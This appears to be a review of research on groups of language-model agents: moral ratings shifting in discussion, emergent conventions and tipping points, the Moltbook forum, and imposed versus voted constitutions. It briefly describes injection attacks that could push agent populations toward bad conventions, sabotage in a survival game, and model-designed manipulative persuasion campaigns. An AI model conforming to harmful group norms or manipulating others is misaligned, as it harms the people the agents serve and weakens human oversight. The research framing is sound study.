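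Wording had large effects of its own. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so a consistent model would have kept the same score. For example, a statement approving of a painful experiment that would guarantee a painkiller for millions became one approving of letting the millions suffer. Most models' scores for instrumental harm changed considerably, and some crossed the neutral point. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found similar problems with the trolley dilemma. GPT-4o often refused to answer "Should I…?", but gave utilitarian answers when asked whether the act was morally permissible. The solo and group prompts in the 2025 experiment also differed in wording, which might explain part of the shift.

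Newer models may be harder to sway. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had a model rate a moral dilemma, read arguments from three other copies with assigned positions, and then rate it again. They measured the change in the probability the model assigned to its initial answer. This probability fell with each extra opponent in the two weakest models. The five stronger models, which included GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, became more confident of their initial answer even when two copies opposed it and one supported it. When all three copies opposed it, three of the five stronger models became less confident. After unanimous opposition, the stronger models gave their initial answer a probability below one half in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the weaker ones.

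This does not show that strong models avoid the shift. Two copies that both start at a rating of 2 don't face an opposing majority, so resistance to majorities would not stop them from raising their ratings together. Wang and Koch also found that models closed 30 to 50% of the gap when an argument favoured a rating one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% when the rating was four or more points away. In the discussion about the two children, neither copy raised its rating by more than two points at a time. A series of small steps may move a group further than a single argument for the final rating would, though none of these studies tested this directly.

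All these experiments measured opinions about invented, often extreme cases. A robot that rates secret medication at 5 might still refuse to crush the tablet, or it might crush it despite giving a lower rating if its instructions stressed the woman's survival. The six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested also have newer successors, so the table's figures are a poor guide to how large the shift is in current products.

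### Groups of different models

If the two care robots use models from different developers, the developers cannot simply average the robots' solo ratings to predict their joint answer. Erisken and colleagues also formed groups with one copy of each of their six models. The groups' answers to the original statements about instrumental harm differed clearly from the average of their members' solo answers, but the difference disappeared with the reversed wording.

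The same experiment suggests that the choice of models matters. Another language model classified the reasons that agents in same-model groups gave for their answers. It attributed 62.8% of Claude's relevant responses to peer pressure, meaning that the agent cited the other agents' views as its reason for changing its answer, compared with 0.2% of Gemini's. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but replacing one model with another could plausibly change how quickly a group agrees.

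In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), mixed groups of GPT, Claude and Gemini models also rarely failed to reach a consensus when they took turns debating dilemmas. Human groups seem to remain divided more often. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave model agents the initial beliefs of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, and the model groups reached complete agreement more often than the human groups had. A firm that used copies of a model to forecast a hospital ethics committee's decision might therefore expect too much agreement.

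Polling the members before a discussion can help predict what they will agree on when they initially disagree. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous chose the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases, though the questions were not specifically moral. A poll would also have done little to predict the result for the two copies that began at 2 and 3 and finished at 6 and 7.

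It is unclear how much variety a group gains by including models from different developers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked models from six developers to judge 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing. Models from the same developer tended to give similar weight to care, fairness, loyalty and other concerns. OpenAI's models, for example, were especially lenient about disloyalty. However, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed with one another about the reasons for a moral judgment more than human annotators did. Models from different developers might therefore start from different positions and still overlook the same objection.

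### Ways to limit the shift

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding a dissenter to the group, but did not test this. It might work, because in the experiment with assigned positions, a single ally was enough to keep the stronger models from giving way to two opponents. A copy instructed to defend the woman's right to refuse treatment might help another copy maintain its initial objection. But an ally might also help a copy that initially favoured deceiving her maintain that view, so the designer would have to decide which position the added copy should defend.

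*MAEBE* also tested an arrangement in which the agents communicated only through a supervisor. When the supervisor was instructed to push agents away from their first answers and towards a new agreement, the share of responses that cited peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. A supervisor that only encouraged agreement did not reliably persuade the other agents to adopt its own usual way of reasoning, so making a well-behaved model the supervisor would give a designer only limited control.

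A firm could also try to offset the group shift by training its robots to give more weight to duties. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers, to strengthen either utilitarian reasoning or reasoning from duties. On new dilemmas, one model's score for utilitarian alignment rose from 0.207 to 0.964. But these results are for single models, and copies trained to give more weight to duties might still shift away from them during discussion.

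A firm could also combine the agents' judgments without any discussion. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models independently score everyday dilemmas from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable). Their algorithm estimates from these scores the probability that an act is acceptable, then uses that estimate to work out how reliable each model is. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much, and gives more weight to the more reliable models. The researchers then adjusted how an outlying model represents terms such as "deontology" (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) to bring its scores closer to the consensus.

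With copies of one model, a plain average of independent ratings would be enough to avoid a shift caused by discussion. With different models, the weighting has a drawback, because the algorithm treats a model as reliable when its scores fit the collective estimate. If most models approved of hiding medicine in tea, one that objected to the deception might lose influence for objecting. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than a single true answer, and they distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding. But the weights depend only on the scores, which don't show whether an outlier reflects a plausible minority view or a misunderstanding.

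Separate ratings also prevent agents from telling each other things that should change their minds. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied discussions of ethical and news material in which stances became more alike while facts dropped out of the conversation, and it recommends checking whether evidence and legitimate disagreement survive. The care robots could first exchange facts, such as the woman's reason for refusing the antibiotic, and then rate the plan separately. The timing matters because in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a separate ballot could correct some wrong decisions if it was held before a debate but had no effect if it was held afterward. If the two ratings differed, the robots could ask the woman's doctor before discussing the plan further.

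## Conventions that form in large groups of agents

When two or three copies of a model discuss a case, each reads everything the others write. In a retirement village with hundreds of care robots, most of the robots would never meet, but they could still end up with a common rule if each one adjusted to the few it dealt with. Researchers have studied this process mainly with rules that have no moral content, such as which letter of the alphabet to say.

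### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. (The journal *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.) The game works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
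3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five encounters, with both players' choices and its own score.
5. The program picks another pair.

The names were single letters, which the program listed in a new random order each time. Every population consisted of copies of one model, either Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions described a game with one other player and told the agent to maximize its own points. They did not mention a population, and the agents earned no extra points if the whole group agreed.

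When groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters, most early encounters failed, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became more popular than the others, and soon everyone used it. Groups using three of the four models agreed on a letter by round 15, on a time scale adjusted for group size, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed at a similar speed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

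### A bias that no single agent has

If the agents have no preference between two letters, each letter should win about half the time. The researchers tested this with Q and M. They asked thousands of agents with empty memories to choose, then ran 40 populations of each model.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
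| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%, yet the Llama populations nearly always chose M. The evidence for Claude is weaker because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. After a successful first encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a failure it almost always switched. These reactions were the same for both letters, but the reactions to two failures were not. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third encounter, about 56% of choices were M. Agents then met partners playing M more often, succeeded with it more often, and repeated it.

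Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this. Watching only the start of the game could also mislead, because Llama 3.1 agents chose M slightly less than half the time in the second encounter. However, someone who ran 40 complete populations could confidently predict the result of the forty-first if it used the same names. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in every run, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

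Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and recommended repeating any choice that had worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked described a game against a single opponent. If each agent stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would stick with different letters and the group would never agree. Recognizing the game also doesn't determine whether an agent should say Q or M. The models may well have learned from their training data to repeat what works, but the reply is convincing that a designer could not use this to predict which letter wins.

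### How a minority overturns a convention

Once a group has settled on a letter, a few agents that always use a different letter can sometimes change everyone's choice. Researchers call these agents a committed minority, and the smallest share of the group they need to succeed is the tipping point.

A simplified example shows why there is a tipping point at all. Suppose that in a very large population everyone uses the old option, except for a fraction c that always uses the new one. In each round, every agent meets five random partners. Then all the uncommitted agents update at once, and each adopts whichever option most of its five partners used. If a share x of the population uses the new option, the chance that at least three of five partners use it is

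f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵,

and the share in the next round is c + (1 − c)f(x).

When 10% of agents are committed, f(0.1) is 0.9%, so the share rises from 10% to 10.8%. When 20% are committed, f(0.2) is 5.8%, so the share rises from 20% to 24.6%.

| Round | 10% committed | 20% committed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 31.0% |
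| 5 | 11.0% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 11.0% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 88.7% |
| 12 | 11.0% | over 99.9% |

In the first case, the new option stalls at 11%. In the second, agents who switch in one round make others more likely to switch in the next. The tipping point is a committed share of about 16.5%. When 16% are committed, use of the new option stalls at about 23% of the population, but when 17% are committed, nearly everyone eventually adopts it.

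The tipping point changes if the agents favor one option. If two of five partners are enough to make an agent use the new option, a committed minority of about 3% will tip the population, but if it takes four of five, the minority must be about 40%. A shorter memory also lowers the tipping point. If agents go by the majority of three partners instead of five, it falls from 16.5% to 11%, because a small minority is more likely to dominate a small sample.

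Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the real version with populations that had already settled on M or Q.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Committed agents had to be a majority to overturn M among Llama 2 agents. Claude populations needed the same number of committed agents for both letters, which fits with the evidence of bias in Claude being weak. The Llama 3 figures are hard to compare with the others because those agents remembered only three encounters, which alone could have made them easier to sway.

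Groups of people also have tipping points. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which ten groups settled on a name, and researchers then added bots that promoted a different name and made up 15% to 35% of the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a tipping point of 25% from such experiments.

A designer can use a tipping point to fix a bad convention without changing every agent. If the robots in the retirement village had started reporting everything to each other, a manufacturer that supplied a fifth of them might end the habit by updating only its own. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn about injection attacks, in which someone plants text that changes what an agent does. An attacker who took over enough agents this way could get the rest to adopt a bad convention. Prediction is hardest near the threshold,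 where one extra percentage point decides the outcome.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked how large a group can get before it stops agreeing. They started with the agents split evenly between two meaningless options. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents and their current choices, then chose again. The agents had no memory or reward, and their instructions didn't tell them to agree.

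For nine of the ten models they tested, one formula fitted the results well. Let m be the lead of option A, meaning the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B. The chance that an agent picks A is

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the "majority force", and it measures how strongly the model follows the crowd.

Suppose 60% of the agents hold A, so m = 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent picks A 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 3, it picks A 77% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. The threshold is β = 1, where an agent picks A almost exactly as often as the others hold it while the lead is small.

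Full agreement requires a higher β, because agents occasionally pick the less popular option. With β = 2, an agent in a unanimous group dissents about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 therefore averages about one dissenter per round and often has moments with none, while a group of 1,000 averages 18. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that value, the expected time to agree grows exponentially with group size.

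For most models β also fell as the list of other agents got longer, so larger groups had a weaker force and needed a stronger one. The size at which the two cross is the critical group size:

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 (limit not found) |

Groups of 50 agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never reached agreement in 20 simulations. Models that scored higher on a test of knowledge and reasoning could generally agree in larger groups. But there were large exceptions, such as a twelvefold difference in maximum group size between two versions of GPT-4 released a month apart. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be able to agree in larger groups.

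The limit also depends on the situation. Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree in groups much larger than 30 in this experiment, but 200 of them agreed in the naming game, where they had a memory and were rewarded for matching. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its tests, models recognized a strong majority in a list of any length but had trouble recognizing weak majorities in long lists. De Marzo and colleagues had found no comparable decline when models counted, so they link the effect to the social wording of the task. Giving agents the totals instead of a list could test the two explanations. If perception is the problem, a designer could make agreement easier or harder by changing how a platform displays other agents' choices.

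When the final version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo told the news site ScienceAlert that individually well-aligned agents can become collectively misaligned through conformity alone. Öz (2026) reports the remark and the study's limits in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The experiment showed that agents conform, but neither option was better than the other, so it could not show them conforming to something bad.

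### From names to moral rules

Once agents in the naming game have settled on a letter, none of them gains by switching. An agent that says Q when everyone else says M loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a robot that stops helping a helpful partner scores 5 instead of 3. *How groups can foster consensus* (2009) makes the same distinction between conventions, which consensus is enough to establish, and norms, which are for situations where the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The naming game also has no equivalent of the beliefs that support social norms in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account. As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes it, people follow a social norm partly because they believe that others expect them to and may punish them if they don't.

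Some ethical rules do resemble conventions, though. Suppose the companion robots report only serious matters and the medicine robots treat every report as urgent. A companion robot that reported trivia would cause false alarms, and a medicine robot that ignored reports would miss emergencies. If either kind of robot would be worse off for breaking the rule, the rule is self-enforcing. The results about tipping points and hidden biases should then be a reasonable guide, but they are a poor guide to rules that require one robot to make a sacrifice for another.

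Prior preferences can also make conventions easier to predict. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they strongly preferred A from the start, and their populations settled on it. If every robot in the village runs on a model with an equally strong preference about confidentiality, testing one robot may be enough. If the robots come from firms with different views on confidentiality, they still have to bargain.

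A strong preference can also outweigh the influence of the majority. De Marzo and colleagues found that models favoured "yes" over "no" so strongly that an agent did not reliably join the others even when they all supported the same option. Agents might hold on to a moral view in the same way, although copies of a model do shift their moral ratings when they discuss a dilemma. In the simplified example, a preference against the new option raised the tipping point from 16.5% to 40%. An agent that refused to break a promise whatever its partners did would have no tipping point.

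None of these experiments gave agents a moral rule to agree on. Flint Ashery and colleagues name sensitive human norms, such as those about gender and race, as a next step. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the naming-game study for testing only two competing conventions among otherwise identical agents. Every population did use a single model, and all the tipping experiments used two names, but in other experiments some populations had up to 26 names to choose from. A more informative experiment would give agents from different developers two confidentiality rules to choose from and score each agent on its own task.

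### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and published manifestos against humanity. To many observers, the agents looked like a society inventing its own beliefs.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to find out how much of this the agents did on their own. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An owner who tells an agent to post breaks this rhythm. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous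 and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six phenomena that spread widely, including the religion and the manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The first Crustafarian post, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" were still available, sounds like something a person wrote for fun.

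The method is less reliable than these figures suggest. Technical faults can also make an agent post irregularly, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing classes. Li therefore relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, and Li infers that people had reconnected them by hand. But elsewhere in the paper, Li reports a high autonomous rate over the following days and attributes it to the regular agents coming back first because they needed no manual help. These explanations contradict each other, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The basic problem is still real, because a security flaw allowed people to post as any agent.

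This makes other studies of Moltbook hard to interpret. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely adapted to one another and that the platform developed neither lasting leaders nor a stable consensus. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents did converge on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Both could be true if small communities share habits while the platform as a whole does not. But if people wrote or prompted many of the posts, some of the shared habits and some of the failure to adapt may come from those people rather than from the agents.

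Moltbook also differed from the naming game in that agents earned no points for matching and contact mostly went one way. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, whereas both players in the naming game saw each other's choice after every encounter. So a lack of consensus on Moltbook doesn't contradict the laboratory results. Agents with a joint task may be a better comparison. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), agents involved in security incidents in 2026 developed conventions for sharing files and messages. These conventions spread by imitation, though it is unclear how stable they were.

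On Moltbook, four accounts, 0.02% of all users, wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all of them on a single day. In the simplified example, the tipping point depends on how often an agent meets the new option, so a few very active accounts could have the effect of a large committed minority. There is no sign that these four accounts changed any convention, but limiting only the number of accounts on a platform would not stop attackers from trying this.

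Designers had some influence too. Many agents wrote about "my human", a phrase that came from the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Journalists took it for a spontaneous habit. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown and 4.4% afterwards, a drop that Li attributes to a disruption of the automated suggestions. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 (*Governance by Design*, 2026), so one company now controls the place where these agents meet.

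## Rules the agents vote for, compared with rules imposed on them

The robots in a retirement village can settle on a convention that nobody chose, and the manager might dislike it. She could write a rule herself and require every robot to follow it, or let the robots propose and vote on rules. In 2026, researchers compared these two methods using agents built on language models.

### Traffic laws for robots

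Imposed rules for machines are much older than language models. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever their paths crossed might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance and can count on the others to accept. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

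A traffic law can prevent every collision and still be inefficient. One such law, for robots on a square grid, sends them all along a single winding route that visits every point. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot may then need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring point. A second law uses one-way lanes and priority at junctions, and it requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. Under this law, on a large grid with few robots, a trip as long as one side of the grid takes about three times as long as it would for a robot on its own.

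Finding a useful law automatically is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But designers have to solve it only once, as long as the system stays the same.

Prediction is easy here because the theory assumes that everyone obeys. But Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that some laws might be irrational to follow if different designers build the agents. Keeping right avoids this problem because a robot has no reason to break the convention when the others follow it, but the problem remains for laws that require robots to make sacrifices for the group.

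### A search for the best constitution

If the agents run on language models, a designer can give them a constitution, which is a list of principles to follow, written in ordinary English. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) looked for a good one by trial and error in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*.

Their six agents, in two teams of three, spend 40 turns on a 6-by-6 grid. One team needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 stones and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares next to it. It can move, gather, deposit, send messages, give things away, steal or attack, and an attack has a 25% chance of eliminating its target. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so an agent can save itself by working harder or by sabotaging a rival.

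Kumar and colleagues judged each constitution by a stability score:

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

If the result is negative, the score is 0. Productivity is the completed share of the two projects, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. The Overseer eliminates four of the six agents, so survival cannot exceed one third and the score cannot exceed 0.6.

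The search began with a constitution with instructions to sabotage the other team. A language model used the constitution and its results to write a new version, which the agents tested in two complete games. For 30 iterations, the search kept the versions that scored well and had the model rewrite them. Three collections of constitutions developed in parallel and exchanged their best members every five iterations, which made the whole search less likely to get stuck on one mediocre idea. The agents and the rewriting model were both GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

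| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the other team | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority, and most of them read like practical operating instructions. The first begins, "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." The last begins, "Do NOT use ATTACK or STEAL unless directly attacked in the same turn." Under the helpful, harmless and honest constitution, agents spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and gifts, and some broadcast their plans while carrying wood they could have deposited. Under the winning constitution, that share was 0.9%, because each agent could guess what the others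 would do and they had little to discuss.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that designers can discover cooperative norms rather than prescribe them, but the table supports a narrower claim. The helpful, harmless and honest agents never attacked or stole either, so the whole difference between 0.249 and 0.556 comes from productivity. "Deposit first" is good advice for playing this game, and a person who added it to the three original principles might have closed much of the gap without changing the agents' ethics.

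The comparison with Claude is also uneven. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they printed includes an explanation of the game and not the score. Claude also had only one attempt, while the search had feedback from dozens of games.

It was hard to predict which rules the search would find. Three earlier searches that used a single collection of constitutions reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and the last got stuck on constitutions that kept the agents talking. Some constitutions that sound kind did badly. "Altruistic Helper", for example, scored 0.22 because agents passed resources to each other instead of depositing them. Once the search was over, the winning constitution's performance was easy to predict. Its scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.570 over ten games, and a designer could read all seven of its rules before imposing them.

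### The values inside the score

The search gives designers control over the score, so what the score measures matters a great deal. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that any such formula involves value judgments. They describe productivity as the utilitarian part and survival as a concern for the worst-off, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls.

The formula lets gains in productivity offset violence. One attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02, and a rise of four percentage points in productivity raises it by the same amount. A theft that advanced the projects by five points would therefore improve the score. After the tenth incident, further attacks don't lower the score at all. The survival term also does little to protect the worst-off, because the Overseer eliminates four agents under every constitution. In practice, the term only penalizes groups whose members kill each other.

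Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights, and the winning constitution always beat the helpful, harmless and honest one, which always beat sabotage. This suggests the ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights, but a score that measures different things can reverse a ranking. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated a network of 80 agents and had a language model design campaigns to make them cooperate. With no restrictions on the campaigns, 87.3% of the agents cooperated, compared with 77.0% under a constitution that banned fear and exaggeration and penalized pressure. The researchers then multiplied the cooperation rate by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness, and the restricted campaigns scored higher, 0.741 to 0.645. This result is partly built into the definitions, because the simulation reduces an agent's autonomy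 whenever the agent receives more persuasion. Even so, a search would have chosen the manipulative campaigns if it maximized cooperation alone, but not if it maximized the product.

### Three games, with and without a vote

Three of the same researchers, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), then tested in *Internal vs. External* whether agents could do as well by writing their own rules. They ran 180 games with six agents each, again using GPT-OSS-120B. Some groups had no constitution, some had to follow one that the search had found, and the rest started with an empty one and voted on amendments every ten turns. Each agent could propose up to two amendments per vote, and a simple majority decided. The researchers call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate phase, so the agents voted without discussing the proposals.

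The groups played three kinds of game, with ten runs for each method. These are the average stability scores:

| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The imposed rules for the grid were the same seven as before, and groups under them did best. Voted rules did not produce significantly different results from having no rules, and their results were also unpredictable. One group that governed itself scored 0.433, while another had eight attacks or thefts and scored 0.115. All ten groups under the imposed rules had no conflict and scored between 0.438 and 0.500.

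This version of the grid game lasted 80 turns instead of 40. The Overseer went on eliminating agents until none were left, so survival was zero in all 30 games. In the game that scored 0.500, the agents completed both projects, which gave their society the highest "stability" score possible in this version.

In the trading game, neither method helped. Each agent starts with a private stock of goods such as grain and timber, and needs particular amounts of two goods to reach a private goal. Whether it should accept an offer depends on what it has and needs, which someone writing a general rule cannot know. The search produced cautious advice, such as accepting an offer of something you need if you can spare the goods requested in return, which a sensible trader would do anyway. Niranjani and colleagues think the agents' case-by-case judgment matters more in this game than any rule, which fits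 the results.

### Why free-riding pays

The public goods game, a standard experiment in economics, works like a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In each round, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the surviving players, regardless of what each put in.

If all six players contribute their 10 tokens, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and each player gets 15. If one player keeps its tokens while the others contribute theirs, the pool grows from 50 to 75, each player gets 12.5, and the free-rider ends the round with 22.5. Each token contributed returns 1.5/6 = 0.25 to the player who contributed it, so a player earns more in the current round by keeping a token, but the group loses half a token for each one kept.

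Players can also use costly punishment, which means giving up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of an agent that broke a rule. In this game, spending 1 token removes 3 from the target. The table shows the result when one player free-rides, the other five contribute everything, and some of the five each spend 1 token on punishment.

| Number who punish | Free-rider gets | Each punisher gets | Other contributors get |
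|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | – | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | – |

With two punishers, a free-rider still earns more than the 15 tokens from full cooperation. With three, it earns less, because 22.5 − 9 = 13.5. But the Overseer eliminates the poorest player every ten rounds, so players also have to consider their rank, and a free-rider with 13.5 tokens is still richer than everyone else. Four punishers are needed to bring it below the others. Punishing has its own free-rider problem, since a contributor who leaves it to the others keeps one more token than they do.

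The imposed constitution gave every player the same instructions: contribute 10 tokens each round, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less in the previous round, and announce that you will contribute. Groups under this constitution contributed nearly everything. The best voted constitution required players to contribute between 1% and 10% of their wealth and set up a fund for poorer players. Under its rules, shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted", but no part of the program did this.

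Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference in scores to punishment. Their results can't confirm this, because the players under the imposed rules hardly ever had to punish anyone. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, or they may just have followed the instruction to contribute 10. Running the same constitution without its punishment rule would help distinguish these explanations.

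### When the imposed rules become harmful

The search produced its constitution with the multiplier set to 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 1 and to 0.75 while keeping the imposed constitution the same. At 0.75 the pool shrinks, so six players who each contribute all 10 of their tokens get back only 7.5. The constitution still required them to contribute everything and to punish anyone who didn't.

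At a multiplier of 0.75, the imposed rules fell from first place to last, with a productivity score of 0.477, compared with 0.536 for voted rules and 0.513 for no rules. These scores understate the damage because the researchers divided the players' average wealth by the wealth that full contribution would produce. Full contribution produces 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 but only 7.5 at 0.75, so the same income scores twice as high at 0.75. Converting the scores back into tokens makes the three multipliers comparable. The figures in brackets are average tokens per player for each round played.

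| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted rules | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (9.5) | 0.380 (11.3) | 0.470 (14.8) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (8.7) | 0.465 (9.7) | 0.475 (10.0) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (8.4) | 0.536 (8.8) | 0.477 (7.5) |

The score hardly changed under the imposed rules, while the players' income halved. Under the voted rules, the score rose by 0.156 and income fell from 11.3 tokens to 8.8.

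Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules track the incentives, because the voters knew which multiplier they were playing under. Their own figures point to a different explanation. When the multiplier is 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so a group that never punished anyone would average exactly 10 per player. The groups without a constitution averaged 8.7, so punishment must have destroyed the other 1.3. (The paper's appendix gives conflict as zero in all the public goods games, which is incompatible with its scores.)

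The same method works for the other multipliers. Subtracting the overall score from its productivity and survival terms gives the penalty for punishment, which can be used to work out how many tokens the players destroyed and how many they must have contributed. Voters contributed about 3.5 of their 10 tokens both when the multiplier was 1.5 and when it was 0.75, even though every contribution at 0.75 made the group poorer. Players without a constitution adapted to the new incentives, cutting their contributions from about 1.4 tokens to almost none. The voters still ended up richer because they punished each other less.

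The imposed constitution was the worst of the three by any measure at a multiplier of 0.75. But the fault lies in one rule, "contribute 10", which has no exceptions. A rule to contribute everything as long as the pool grows would have worked at all three multipliers. Nothing in the search favored that rule because the search used only a multiplier of 1.5, but a designer could test candidates at several multipliers before choosing one. Niranjani and colleagues suggest using a search to find the first constitution and letting the agents amend it later. Their voters kept contributing to a shrinking pool, so such amendments might not come in time.

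### Why nobody voted for punishment

According to Niranjani and colleagues, no agent proposed costly punishment in any of the 30 voting games in the main comparison. They argue that this is because a group that governs itself is reluctant to sanction its own members, and that this reluctance doesn't constrain an outside search.

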